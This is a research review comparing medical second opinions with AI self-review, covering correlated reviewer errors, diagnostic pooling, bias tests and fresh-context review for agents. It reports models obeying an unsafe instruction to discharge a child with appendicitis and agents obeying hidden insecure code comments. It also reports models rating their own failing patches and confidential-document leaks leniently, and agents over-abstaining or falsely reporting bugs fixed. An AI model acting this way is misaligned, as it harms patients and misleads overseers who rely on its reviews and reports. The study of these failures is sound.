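The prospect of a second opinion can affect the first one. Vashitz, Davidovitch and Pliskin's *Are Second-Opinions Objective?* (2010), an earlier conference report of the same survey, adds that surgeons chose more conservative treatments when they knew the patient would consult someone else afterwards.

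Being influenced is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers chose cases without a clearly best treatment, and a colleague's advice is evidence that a sensible physician would take into account. The problem comes when the patient counts the two opinions as separate evidence. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and each physician is right 80% of the time. If they reach the same diagnosis independently, the probability that it is correct is

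0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 94%

If the second physician adopts the first one's diagnosis, it is still 80%. The patient hears two physicians agree in both cases and can't tell which has happened. Diagnostic momentum can build in the same way, as each clinician who repeats a label seems to confirm it.

One remedy is for the second physician to write down a diagnosis before reading the first. Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock (1990) offer indirect evidence in *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced by the opinions of their colleagues?* Cancer specialists had already said how they would want to be treated in six scenarios. The researchers then sent all 227 of them a summary of everyone's choices and asked again, and most who replied kept their original preference. Having answered first may have made them harder to influence, but the summary also showed wide disagreement,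 which gave them little reason to change their minds. Testing the effect of answering first would require showing the same opinion to some physicians before they answer and to others afterwards.

### Deference and shared evidence

A physician can reach an independent conclusion and still not report it. Jahanzeb describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, who avoided mentioning minor disagreements with the first opinion to protect their relationship with the referring physician. Published rates of changed diagnoses may therefore omit some minor disagreements.

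Greenfield, Pliskin and colleagues interviewed 20 neurologists and 15 orthopaedic surgeons in Israel for *Orthopedic surgeons’ and neurologists’ attitudes towards second opinions* (2012). Most approved of second opinions from outside a hospital. Many said that giving one on a colleague's patient in the same hospital was forbidden, and some called it a "collegial taboo". Physicians at community clinics did not object to a colleague at the same clinic giving one. The sample was small and not random, so the study can't show how common the taboo is, but it suggests that the physicians best placed to notice a colleague's error may be reluctant to point it out.

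Outside consultants have less reason to be loyal to the first team, but they may depend on its work. One neurologist complained about consultants who see a patient for 30 minutes and read the results the hospital team spent two weeks collecting. A consultant who relies on those results can interpret them differently but may not notice that the team never ordered an important test. Hiding the first diagnosis would not solve this problem. The physicians in the spinal study examined each patient themselves and could order new tests, so they were independent of the first surgeon's evidence as well as the conclusion.

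### How shared misses reduce the value of a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If one tends to miss the same errors as the other, the figure is higher. For two reviewers who each miss a share m of errors, and whose misses have a correlation of ρ,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the overlap one would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. (The correlation is defined as this extra overlap divided by m × (1 − m), the variance of one reviewer's misses.) With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5,

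P(both miss) = 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12

The first reviewer misses 20 of every 100 errors. The second reviewer catches 80% of errors in general but only 8 of those 20 (40%), so 12 are still missed. An independent second reviewer would have left only 4.

A less accurate reviewer who makes different mistakes can therefore be a better choice. Someone who misses 30% of errors, independently of the first reviewer, would leave 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% undetected, half as many as the more accurate reviewer who tends to miss the same errors as the first. The same calculation applies to models that review an agent's work.

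Reviewers who never communicate can still have correlated misses, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of all errors are easy, so that each reviewer misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. But even if chance alone determines which errors of each kind they miss, both will miss

0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 6.25%

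of errors, compared with the 4% one would expect from their overall rates. Keeping the reviewers apart prevents one from influencing the other but does not make hard errors any easier.

### Pooling independent diagnoses

Some researchers avoid discussion by collecting diagnoses from people working alone, then combining them. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, did this with 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. The 2,069 participants were mostly residents, with some senior physicians and medical students. Each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave one point to the first diagnosis on a list, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third, then added up the points across the group.

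For example, one physician might list pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, while another lists pneumonia and then heart failure. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points, pulmonary embolism 1 and heart failure 0.5. The method can therefore favour a diagnosis that several people considered over one that a single person put first. A group counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among its top three.

*Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed most of the same cases. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* pooled answers from people who were not experts in skin disease.

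| Study | Group size | One person | Group | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | 2 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 12.5 |
| Barnett and colleagues | 5 | 62.5% | 80.3% | 17.8 |
| Barnett and colleagues | 9 | 62.5% | 85.6% | 23.0 |
| Kurvers and colleagues | 10 | 46% | 76% | 30 |
| Skin lesions, non-experts | 4 | 58.6% | 64.9% | 6.3 |
| Skin lesions, non-experts | 8 | 58.6% | 68.5% | 9.9 |

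In Barnett's study, most of the benefit came from the second person, who added 12.5 percentage points of accuracy. The next seven together added about 10.5. Pairs of non-specialists were also more accurate (77.7%) than single specialists working on cases in their own field (66.3%). In the skin study, eight non-experts did about as well as one expert.

Kurvers and colleagues identified a flaw in the earlier method. Someone who knew the right answer had matched different wordings of the correct diagnosis by hand, but nobody had done the same for the wrong ones. Votes for the correct diagnosis were therefore added together, while votes for a wrong one could be split. Kurvers and colleagues used software to match both correct and wrong diagnoses to a standard medical vocabulary, and pooling still helped. The software discarded the 13% of diagnoses it couldn't match exactly, which may partly explain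 why individual accuracy was only 46%. Discarding them may also have inflated the gain from pooling, since a group has more chances than an individual to word the right diagnosis in a form the software recognises.

A group's list of three gives it more guesses than a person who entered only one diagnosis, which could explain the group's advantage. Barnett and colleagues therefore also compared results with one diagnosis allowed per person and one per group, and groups of nine still gained 19.7 points.

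From their results, we can also estimate an upper limit on the correlation between participants' misses. Each person missed the right diagnosis in 37.5% of cases, so two people with independent misses would both have missed it in 14%. Pairs failed in 25%. In some of these cases, one member had the right diagnosis but it did not make the pair's top three, so both members missed it in at most 25% of cases. Using 25% in the formula gives a correlation of at most about 0.47, apart from sampling error. The participants had never discussed the cases, but they had read the same case descriptions and probably had similar training.

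### When pooling makes things worse

Pooling opinions works badly when most people make the same mistake. With two possible diagnoses and three physicians who are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time if their errors are independent. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is right 35% of the time.

*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of three to nine general practitioners (GPs) by taking the most common diagnosis in each group. Pooling raised accuracy in 8 of 9 cases with written patients. With patients played by actors, whom the GPs had to question themselves, it lowered accuracy in 5 of 12 cases when the GPs had no computer support. Before pooling, the GPs were right 48% of the time with the actors and 63% of the time with the written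 patients. Pooling tended to hurt in the hardest cases, where a patient would most want a second opinion.

Relying on the most confident or most experienced GP was no better. With the actors, confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and following the most experienced member generally made groups less accurate. Groups were more accurate when their members had used a program that suggested diagnoses early in the consultation, and pooling then lowered accuracy in only two of the 12 cases. The suggestions may have helped because they led more individual GPs to the right diagnosis.

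Pooling diagnoses can also do worse than relying on one very good physician. *Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a 2016 study led by Kurvers that used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses and found that a group outperformed its best member only when the members were about equally accurate. If three independent physicians are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The patient would then do better to follow the best physician alone, though it is often hard to know who that is.

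### When one of the opinions comes from an AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared two ways of combining a physician's opinion with an AI's. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised their answers if they wished. The AI also produced a table comparing the two opinions. Other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so the percentages below are scores and not shares of correct diagnoses:

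| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, physician second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI's opinion second, so their improvement to 82% includes anything they gained just by looking at the case again. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3.0 points higher overall than those who saw it second, but the margin of error runs from −1.7 to 7.6. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw it first scored 8.9% higher, which was statistically significant.

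Independence can still be valuable even though physicians did at least as well when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI scored well above physicians working alone, and being influenced by a better adviser raises the average score. The combined scores were no higher than the AI's own, so the trial provides no evidence that physicians and AI corrected each other's mistakes well enough to outscore the AI alone.

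A more accurate adviser can still do harm in some cases. When physicians answered first, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. We can't count these changes for the other group, because those physicians never recorded an answer without the AI. A hospital that shows physicians the AI's answer first will have the same difficulty finding out when the AI misleads them.

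Physicians' answers also influenced the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in its context. The researchers compared the AI's five suggested diagnoses with a physician's initial three for the same case, using 29 cases where the AI had the physician's answers in its context and 29 where it did not. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%) with the answers in its context and in one case (3%) without them. In those 14 cases, at most two of the AI's five suggestions could have been new to the physician.

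The researchers chose this comparison after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 to 1. The comparison did not measure whether the AI's lists became less accurate. Repeating a physician's diagnosis is harmless if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the AI's apparent agreement may make the physician more confident in it. The physician has no way of knowing that the agreement isn't independent.

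GPT-4 is old, and in the search experiments with fictional worlds, newer models differed widely in how much a user's wrong suggestion misled them.

Other studies also find that AI advice helps physicians, but they provide less evidence about the order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 65% without it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

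In Everett's trial, the developers could have made the AI's first analysis independent by sending it only the case, saving its list of diagnoses, and then showing it the physician's answers for comparison. The physician could also have answered before seeing the AI's list. This would have added a step, but the developers would not have had to rely on the model to follow the instruction to ignore the physician's answers.

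## Tests of self-review instructions and checklists in AI agents

Researchers have tested several of the medical remedies that involve self-review by telling agents to look for evidence against a hypothesis, follow a checklist or check an answer before committing to it.

### Trying to break one's own rule

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fit. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" can test 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, hear "yes" both times, and become more confident in the wrong rule.

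Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a version of this game. The model starts with a triple that fits four rules, including the hidden one. In each of 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes a new triple and is told whether that triple fits, but never whether its guess is right. Each model played 80 games, with hidden rules such as "all numbers are odd" and "the numbers descend".

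Following Wason, the researchers called a test compatible if the triple fit the model's current guess and incompatible if it did not. They then calculated the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, so 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones. Wason's participants averaged 1.79 if their first announced rule was right and 0.24 if it was wrong. The study covered eight models from 2024 and 2025, three of them both with and without thinking mode, for a total of eleven set-ups. The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so in every set-up the model mostly proposed triples that fit its guess.

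Jhaveri and colleagues then added one of two instructions taken from studies of people. Think-in-Opposites instructs the model to pick a feature of the example and propose a triple with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal instructs it to find two rules, one for triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other triples, called MED. The model then receives "DAX" or "MED" as feedback instead of "yes" or "no".

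In their sample games, the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even, and the first triple is 12, −36, −36. Without the second instruction, Dual-Goal, the model guesses that the last two numbers are equal. It tests 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, gets "yes" both times and keeps its guess. With Dual-Goal, it starts from the same guess but tests 2-4-6, whose last two numbers differ. The answer is DAX, so the guess must be wrong, and the model switches to "all even". It then tests 2-4-5, gets MED and keeps the new rule, which is correct.

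Averaging the success rates gives:

| Set-ups | No added instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues emphasise an improvement from 42% to 56%, which is the average for the two instructions in thinking mode only. Without thinking mode, Dual-Goal made models worse, perhaps because they had to produce two rules without being able to reason about them first.

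More incompatible tests are not always better. In the sample game, the compatible test 3-5-5 would have refuted the wrong guess just as well as 2-4-6 did. Compatible tests are also useful when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. If a model guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all end in 1", testing 3-5-7 can show that the guess is wrong. Several of the rules about number properties are narrow, such as "all prime", which may be why Dual-Goal lowered success on that group in four of the six thinking set-ups. On rules about signs, such as "all negative", it raised Qwen3-14B's successes from 1 to 11 out of 15 games. Each group contains only 15 or 25 games, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

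The ratio also can't fully explain success. Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A game counted as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, even if the model later dropped that guess. An instruction that makes a model change its guess more often therefore gives it more chances to succeed, even if its tests don't improve. Scoring only the final guess would show how much of the gain comes from better testing.

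### Training a model to do it unprompted

Because an instruction only works if someone includes it, Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction, but removed the instruction from the training examples. They then tested the models on new number rules and two other kinds of task. In the Blicket test, the model places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on and by what rule. In the mathematics tests, the model gets up to five more attempts after a wrong answer.

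| Task | Qwen3-8B before and after | Qwen3-32B before and after |
|---|---|---|
| New number rules | 21% → 35% | 41% → 64% |
| Blicket test | 32% → 34% | 57% → 77% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 33% → 60% | 73% → 80% |
| BeyondAIME mathematics | 30% → 40% | 52% → 54% |

The larger model's gains were statistically significant on the number rules and the Blicket test, while the smaller model's were significant only in mathematics. If the training had taught both models a general habit of questioning their hypotheses, one would expect the smaller model to improve on the Blicket test too. The larger model's small gains in mathematics are less surprising because it had less room to improve there.

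The mathematics result is also only indirectly about commitment. The researchers told the model each time that its answer was wrong, so it never had to detect the error itself. The training may have made it more likely to try a different approach after being told that the first had failed. That would be useful to a coding agent whose tests keep failing, but less so to one that has no sign that anything is wrong.

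### Telling agents to seek contrary evidence

In the number game, the model's guess is its own. The search experiments in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tested similar instructions on agents that had received a wrong answer from the user. One instruction told the agent to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. Xiao and Yu tried both on six models and recorded how often the agent opened counter-evidence and how often it answered correctly:

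| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opened it | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened it | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

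All figures are changes in percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the first instruction restored 40 of the 42 points lost to the wrong suggestion. Evidently, the model could evaluate the evidence once it had it, but had not been looking for it. Reading both sides helped less, probably because an agent can't open a source for a candidate that its searches never found.

MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence under the first instruction but became less accurate. It had often given the user's wrong answer even after opening such evidence, and neither instruction covers how to judge conflicting documents. An instruction to prefer firsthand records, which were the reliable ones in these worlds, might therefore have helped it more than one to read further.

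GLM-5 showed the reverse pattern. With the instruction, it gained 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 it had lost to the suggestion, but opened hardly any more counter-evidence. Even without a suggestion, it gave no answer in about a fifth of trials, so the instruction, which was meant to loosen commitment, may have helped partly by making the model more likely to commit to an answer.

The wrong suggestion had not detectably harmed Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, and the instructions did not noticeably change it. That is reassuring, but Xiao and Yu describe these comparisons as exploratory and tested the instructions only with wrong suggestions. An agent told to search for evidence against a correct suggestion might find a misleading document and abandon the right answer, so an obvious next step would be to test the instructions with correct suggestions.

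### A checklist for outage agents

The closest thing to a diagnostic checklist for agents is DiagGuard, which Lu and colleagues built from the failures they had found in recorded investigations of outages. It leaves the diagnostic agent as it is and adds three steps through prompts and tools:

1. *A profile of the search space.* Before its first query, the agent gets a summary of what the available data contain. An agent that sees only the names of tables may never think to examine storage nodes, while a profile can draw its attention to them.
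2. *A self-audit.* Also before investigating, the agent goes through rules based on common mistakes, such as failing to compare the incident with a healthy period or treating missing data as a sign of health.
3. *A soundness check.* When the agent drafts a diagnosis, it must reconcile it with the evidence it has gathered before committing to it.

None of the steps contains the answer, and the rules were the same in every test. In the disk fault case described earlier, the plain agent blamed a noisy advertising service, but the agent with DiagGuard went on to examine the infrastructure and named the faulty storage node.

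Lu and colleagues tested DiagGuard on two systems other than the one that had supplied the failures. Accuracy rose in all fourteen combinations of agent program and model, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Twelve of these combinations used the same 57 incidents, so they are not independent confirmations. On those incidents, a gain of 3.5 points means two more correct diagnoses. The program with the largest gain had diagnosed only 2 of the 57 correctly without the checks. The strongest program, ThinkDepth.ai, gained 3.5 and 7.0 points on the same incidents with its two models.

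A larger test used 400 incidents and five runs of each version, with ThinkDepth.ai and the Doubao model:

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Tokens per incident |
|---|---|---|
| No added steps | 43.5% | 177,000 |
| Profile only | 48.0% | 212,000 |
| Self-audit and soundness check only | 47.6% | 344,000 |
| All three | 52.5% | 319,000 |

The two parts improved accuracy by similar amounts. Their combined gain of 9.0 points is close to the sum of their separate gains, so they probably prevent different errors. The profile added 20% to the agent's token use, while the self-audit and soundness check together nearly doubled it. Lu and colleagues did not test those two steps separately in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the soundness check, the only step that takes place after the agent has formed a hypothesis it could be committed to.

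The changes in failure types suggest that DiagGuard mostly makes agents more thorough. Across the runs on the 57 incidents, the share in which the agent asserted a link between two services without testing it fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, and the share in which it abandoned a source of evidence after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. These were the largest reductions, and neither failure involves keeping a hypothesis despite conflicting evidence. As with MiniMax, collecting more evidence did not make agents better at interpreting it. They misunderstood what a signal meant about as often as before, in 13.6% of runs compared with 11.8%.

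### Errors a model leaves in its own text

A soundness check can only work if the model can recognise a mistake in its own draft. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by planting the same error either in the user's message, which the model replies to, or in the model's own answer, which the model continues. In Tsui's example, when the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, the model objects and gives 2. When the model's own answer begins with "The answer is 3", the model stops there without correcting it.

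Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error moves from the user's message to the model's own answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On average, 14 open models that do not reason before answering recovered from errors in their own answers 64.5% less often than from the same errors in users' messages. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own answers. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the question and the error are identical in both cases.

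The error's position in the conversation could also explain the result, as could the model's attachment to its own words. An answer that already includes "The answer is 3" looks complete, so the model will most likely end it there, whereas a user's message always requires a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who made the error from where it falls in the conversation. A test could separate them by leaving the error in the model's answer and having the user ask for a check in a new message, which is also closer to how developers set up self-review.

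Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to roughly 7%. This fits the idea that the models were stopping too soon, since a model is unlikely to end its answer right after "Wait". Tsui also identified a direction in two models' internal activations that distinguishes the two placements of the error. Shifting the activations along this direction made the models correct more of the errors in their own answers. But "Wait" barely shifted the activations that way, so it apparently does not work by making the model treat its text as someone else's.

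Training data may explain the blind spot. The typical example in the ordinary instruction-training data that Tsui examined contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical one written by reasoning models contained dozens. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy after an error in its own answer from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it. Agents that already reason at length would probably gain little from the word. Their problem is more often the one Kang and colleagues found, where a model rechecks an answer many times and confirms it.

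These figures also overstate how many real errors "Wait" would catch. Planted errors are often ones the model would not have made, so it tends to have the knowledge to correct them. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They missed the rest either because they lacked the knowledge or for some other reason. Every case in the benchmark contains an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

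### Prompts that tell a model when not to answer

Agents can also commit to an answer before they have enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether a prompt could prevent this on medical questions. They told models to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing context, direct urgent cases to care and refuse unsafe requests.

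One test used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. The researchers removed the right option from half of the questions and told the models that they could abstain. Another used 861 realistic questions from HealthBench, and a third used 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate answers, without and with the safety prompt:

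| Model | MedQA, right option removed | HealthBench | Provocative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

The prompt helped every model in every test, but much of the problem remained. Grok 3 improved most on questions without a right option but became less accurate on questions that had one. The other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on those questions, averaged over MedQA and a similar set of African medical questions. The prompt made these four abstain more often, mainly on questions without a right option.

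When cases lacked information, models without the safety prompt answered inappropriately in 5% to 36% of the urgent ones and 73% to 96% of those that seemed harmless. A general instruction to be careful when uncertain may do little in the seemingly harmless cases, because nothing in the question signals a problem. A rule that lists which missing facts to ask for would not depend on the model detecting uncertainty.

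The provocative questions partly measure obedience. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, and sometimes named appendicitis as the likely diagnosis in the same notes. In those cases, the models followed a bad instruction despite having the right diagnosis, rather than settling on a wrong diagnosis too early.

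Handler and colleagues also tested models that had not already given an answer, so their results can't be used to predict whether the same prompt would make an agent give up a diagnosis it had held for 40 steps.

### When checking makes agents too cautious

A coding agent that gets a bug report normally assumes there is a bug to fix. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would drop that assumption. Their benchmark, FixedBench, has 200 real bug reports for which the correct fix is already in the code, so the agent should leave everything except tests and documentation alone. With only the bug report as a prompt, agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Some changed the code even after finding that the bug was gone.

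Gloaguen and colleagues then compared four prompts on two models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 80.5 | 88.5 |

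A forcing rule to reproduce the bug first helped only when the prompt also said that doing nothing was an acceptable result. On its own, the rule made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse, even though an agent that fails to reproduce a bug has strong evidence that there is nothing to fix. More reasoning did not substitute for that permission, since raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest of four levels changed its rate only from 61.5% to 65.8%, well within the margin of error. The agents seem to have been committed more to the task as the user had framed it than to a hypothesis of their own.

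The successful prompt also made the models more likely to leave faulty code unchanged. In 150 further cases, the researchers replaced the correct fix with a wrong or incomplete one from a weaker model. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the option to abstain, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Under each of these prompts, both agents left the code alone at least as often when the fix was wrong as when it was right. The prompt therefore seems to have made the agents less inclined to edit without making them better at telling a good fix from a bad one, though the comparison is imperfect because the half-fixed bugs were harder. On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, the same prompt did not lower the agents' success rate, which suggests that the existing patch misled them.

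The extra abstentions prevented few successful repairs, because the agents' edits in these cases rarely worked. The share of half-fixed bugs that GPT-5.4 mini repaired fell from 5.3% to 2.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But an agent that wrongly reports a bug as resolved can also do harm if a maintainer believes it and closes the report. A stricter rule could require the agent, before abstaining, to show a test that fails on the old code and passes on the current code. If the test covers the whole bug, this would make the agent check the existing patch against the reported problem.

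Instructions had larger and more varied effects on agents than on participants in the medical trials. In both fields, a reminder seems to work best when a person or model has the necessary skill but has skipped a step, as with GPT-5.6 Sol and the cardiology residents who used an ECG checklist. Prompts to reconsider have also sometimes made both people and models do worse on cases they would otherwise have handled correctly.

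## Tests of separate reviewers, fresh contexts and restarts

Telling an agent to reconsider leaves its earlier answer in the context. Developers can instead send the work to a reviewer that never saw the conversation, keep the agent's conclusions out of its notes, or restart the run.

### The same patch in a new context

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models rate an action differently when the conversation presents it as their own. In one test, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated how correct it was. The model gave the rating in the same turn as the patch, in its next turn, or in a new context where the patch arrived in a user's message. The issue's official tests showed whether the patch worked.

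The researchers measured the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Ratings rose most for failing patches, which are the ones a review needs to catch.

Lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, because the same model recognised the failing patches almost perfectly when they came from a user. (A score of 0.99 also suggests that these failures were fairly easy to spot.)

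In Tsui's experiment, a model might have left its own error alone only because its answer already looked complete. Here the user asks for a rating in a new message, so the model has to respond. In the coding test, placing another model's patch in the rater's own earlier turn then did little harm. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself, so a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of patches it didn't write could miss the problem.

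The shift can be large enough to change a decision. In another test, the researchers hid comments in the code telling the model to do something insecure, and kept the cases where it obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when reviewing it as its own. In a simulation with company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals the other way were a fifth to a tenth as common.

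Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on the bias. By contrast, thinking mode removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, and reasoning models mostly lacked the blind spot Tsui described. Longer reasoning may help a model notice mistakes as it works without making it judge finished work more strictly.

Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 only in short exchanges. The bias could be stronger in a long run, where the context also contains the agent's arguments for what it did. It could be weaker if the patch is hundreds of steps back when someone asks for a review.

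### Why a label makes little difference

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* found no detectable effect of provenance in its dead-end experiments. Xiao and Yu put the summary of earlier work in the user's message in both conditions and changed only its stated author, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with these results.

Khullar and colleagues tried a similar change and got a similar result. They showed models insecure patches in a new context and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or did not mention the author. Each model's average ratings across the three versions typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Both studies suggest that telling a model who wrote the work has little effect. It matters more whether the work appears in the model's own turn and whether the model produced it.

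The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is harder to reconcile with these findings, because changing the stated author made a large difference. The difference may have arisen only because the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown.

Developers will probably gain little from telling an agent to "review this as if a colleague wrote it" if the work stays in the same context. The context seems to be what matters, and moving the work to a new one takes little effort.

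### Fresh sessions and repeated reviews

A better rating does not guarantee a better list of errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of work, a mixture of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the work and planted five errors in each piece. The same model then reviewed it under four conditions. F1 combines the share of planted errors that the review found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error:

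| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reports that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | The full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | The full history and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

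The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. Song had first reported a significant lead over both. Song then rechecked the records and excluded one run of the single review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the lead over the single review would still be significant.

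Even the clear result depends heavily on one run. In the first of three runs, the fresh session scored 37.2% and the repeated review 18.7%, but over the other two they averaged about 24% and 23% respectively. The reviews also differed in language. Those in the original session were in Korean and those in fresh sessions were in English, and the scoring program compared their keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors. It is hard to know which condition this favoured.

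Song's experiment may also understate the value of a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is strongest for work a model has really produced, but the errors in Song's experiment were planted, so even a model that had written the original code was not reviewing its own mistakes. Repeating the experiment with errors the model made while trying to get the work right would test self-review better.

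Reviewers found fewer than a third of the planted errors in every condition, so removing the history leaves most of the problem unsolved. The reviewer is still the same model and will tend to miss the same things, which limits what a second review can add. A second physician's review is limited in the same way when both physicians tend to miss the same things.

### An evaluator that uses the program

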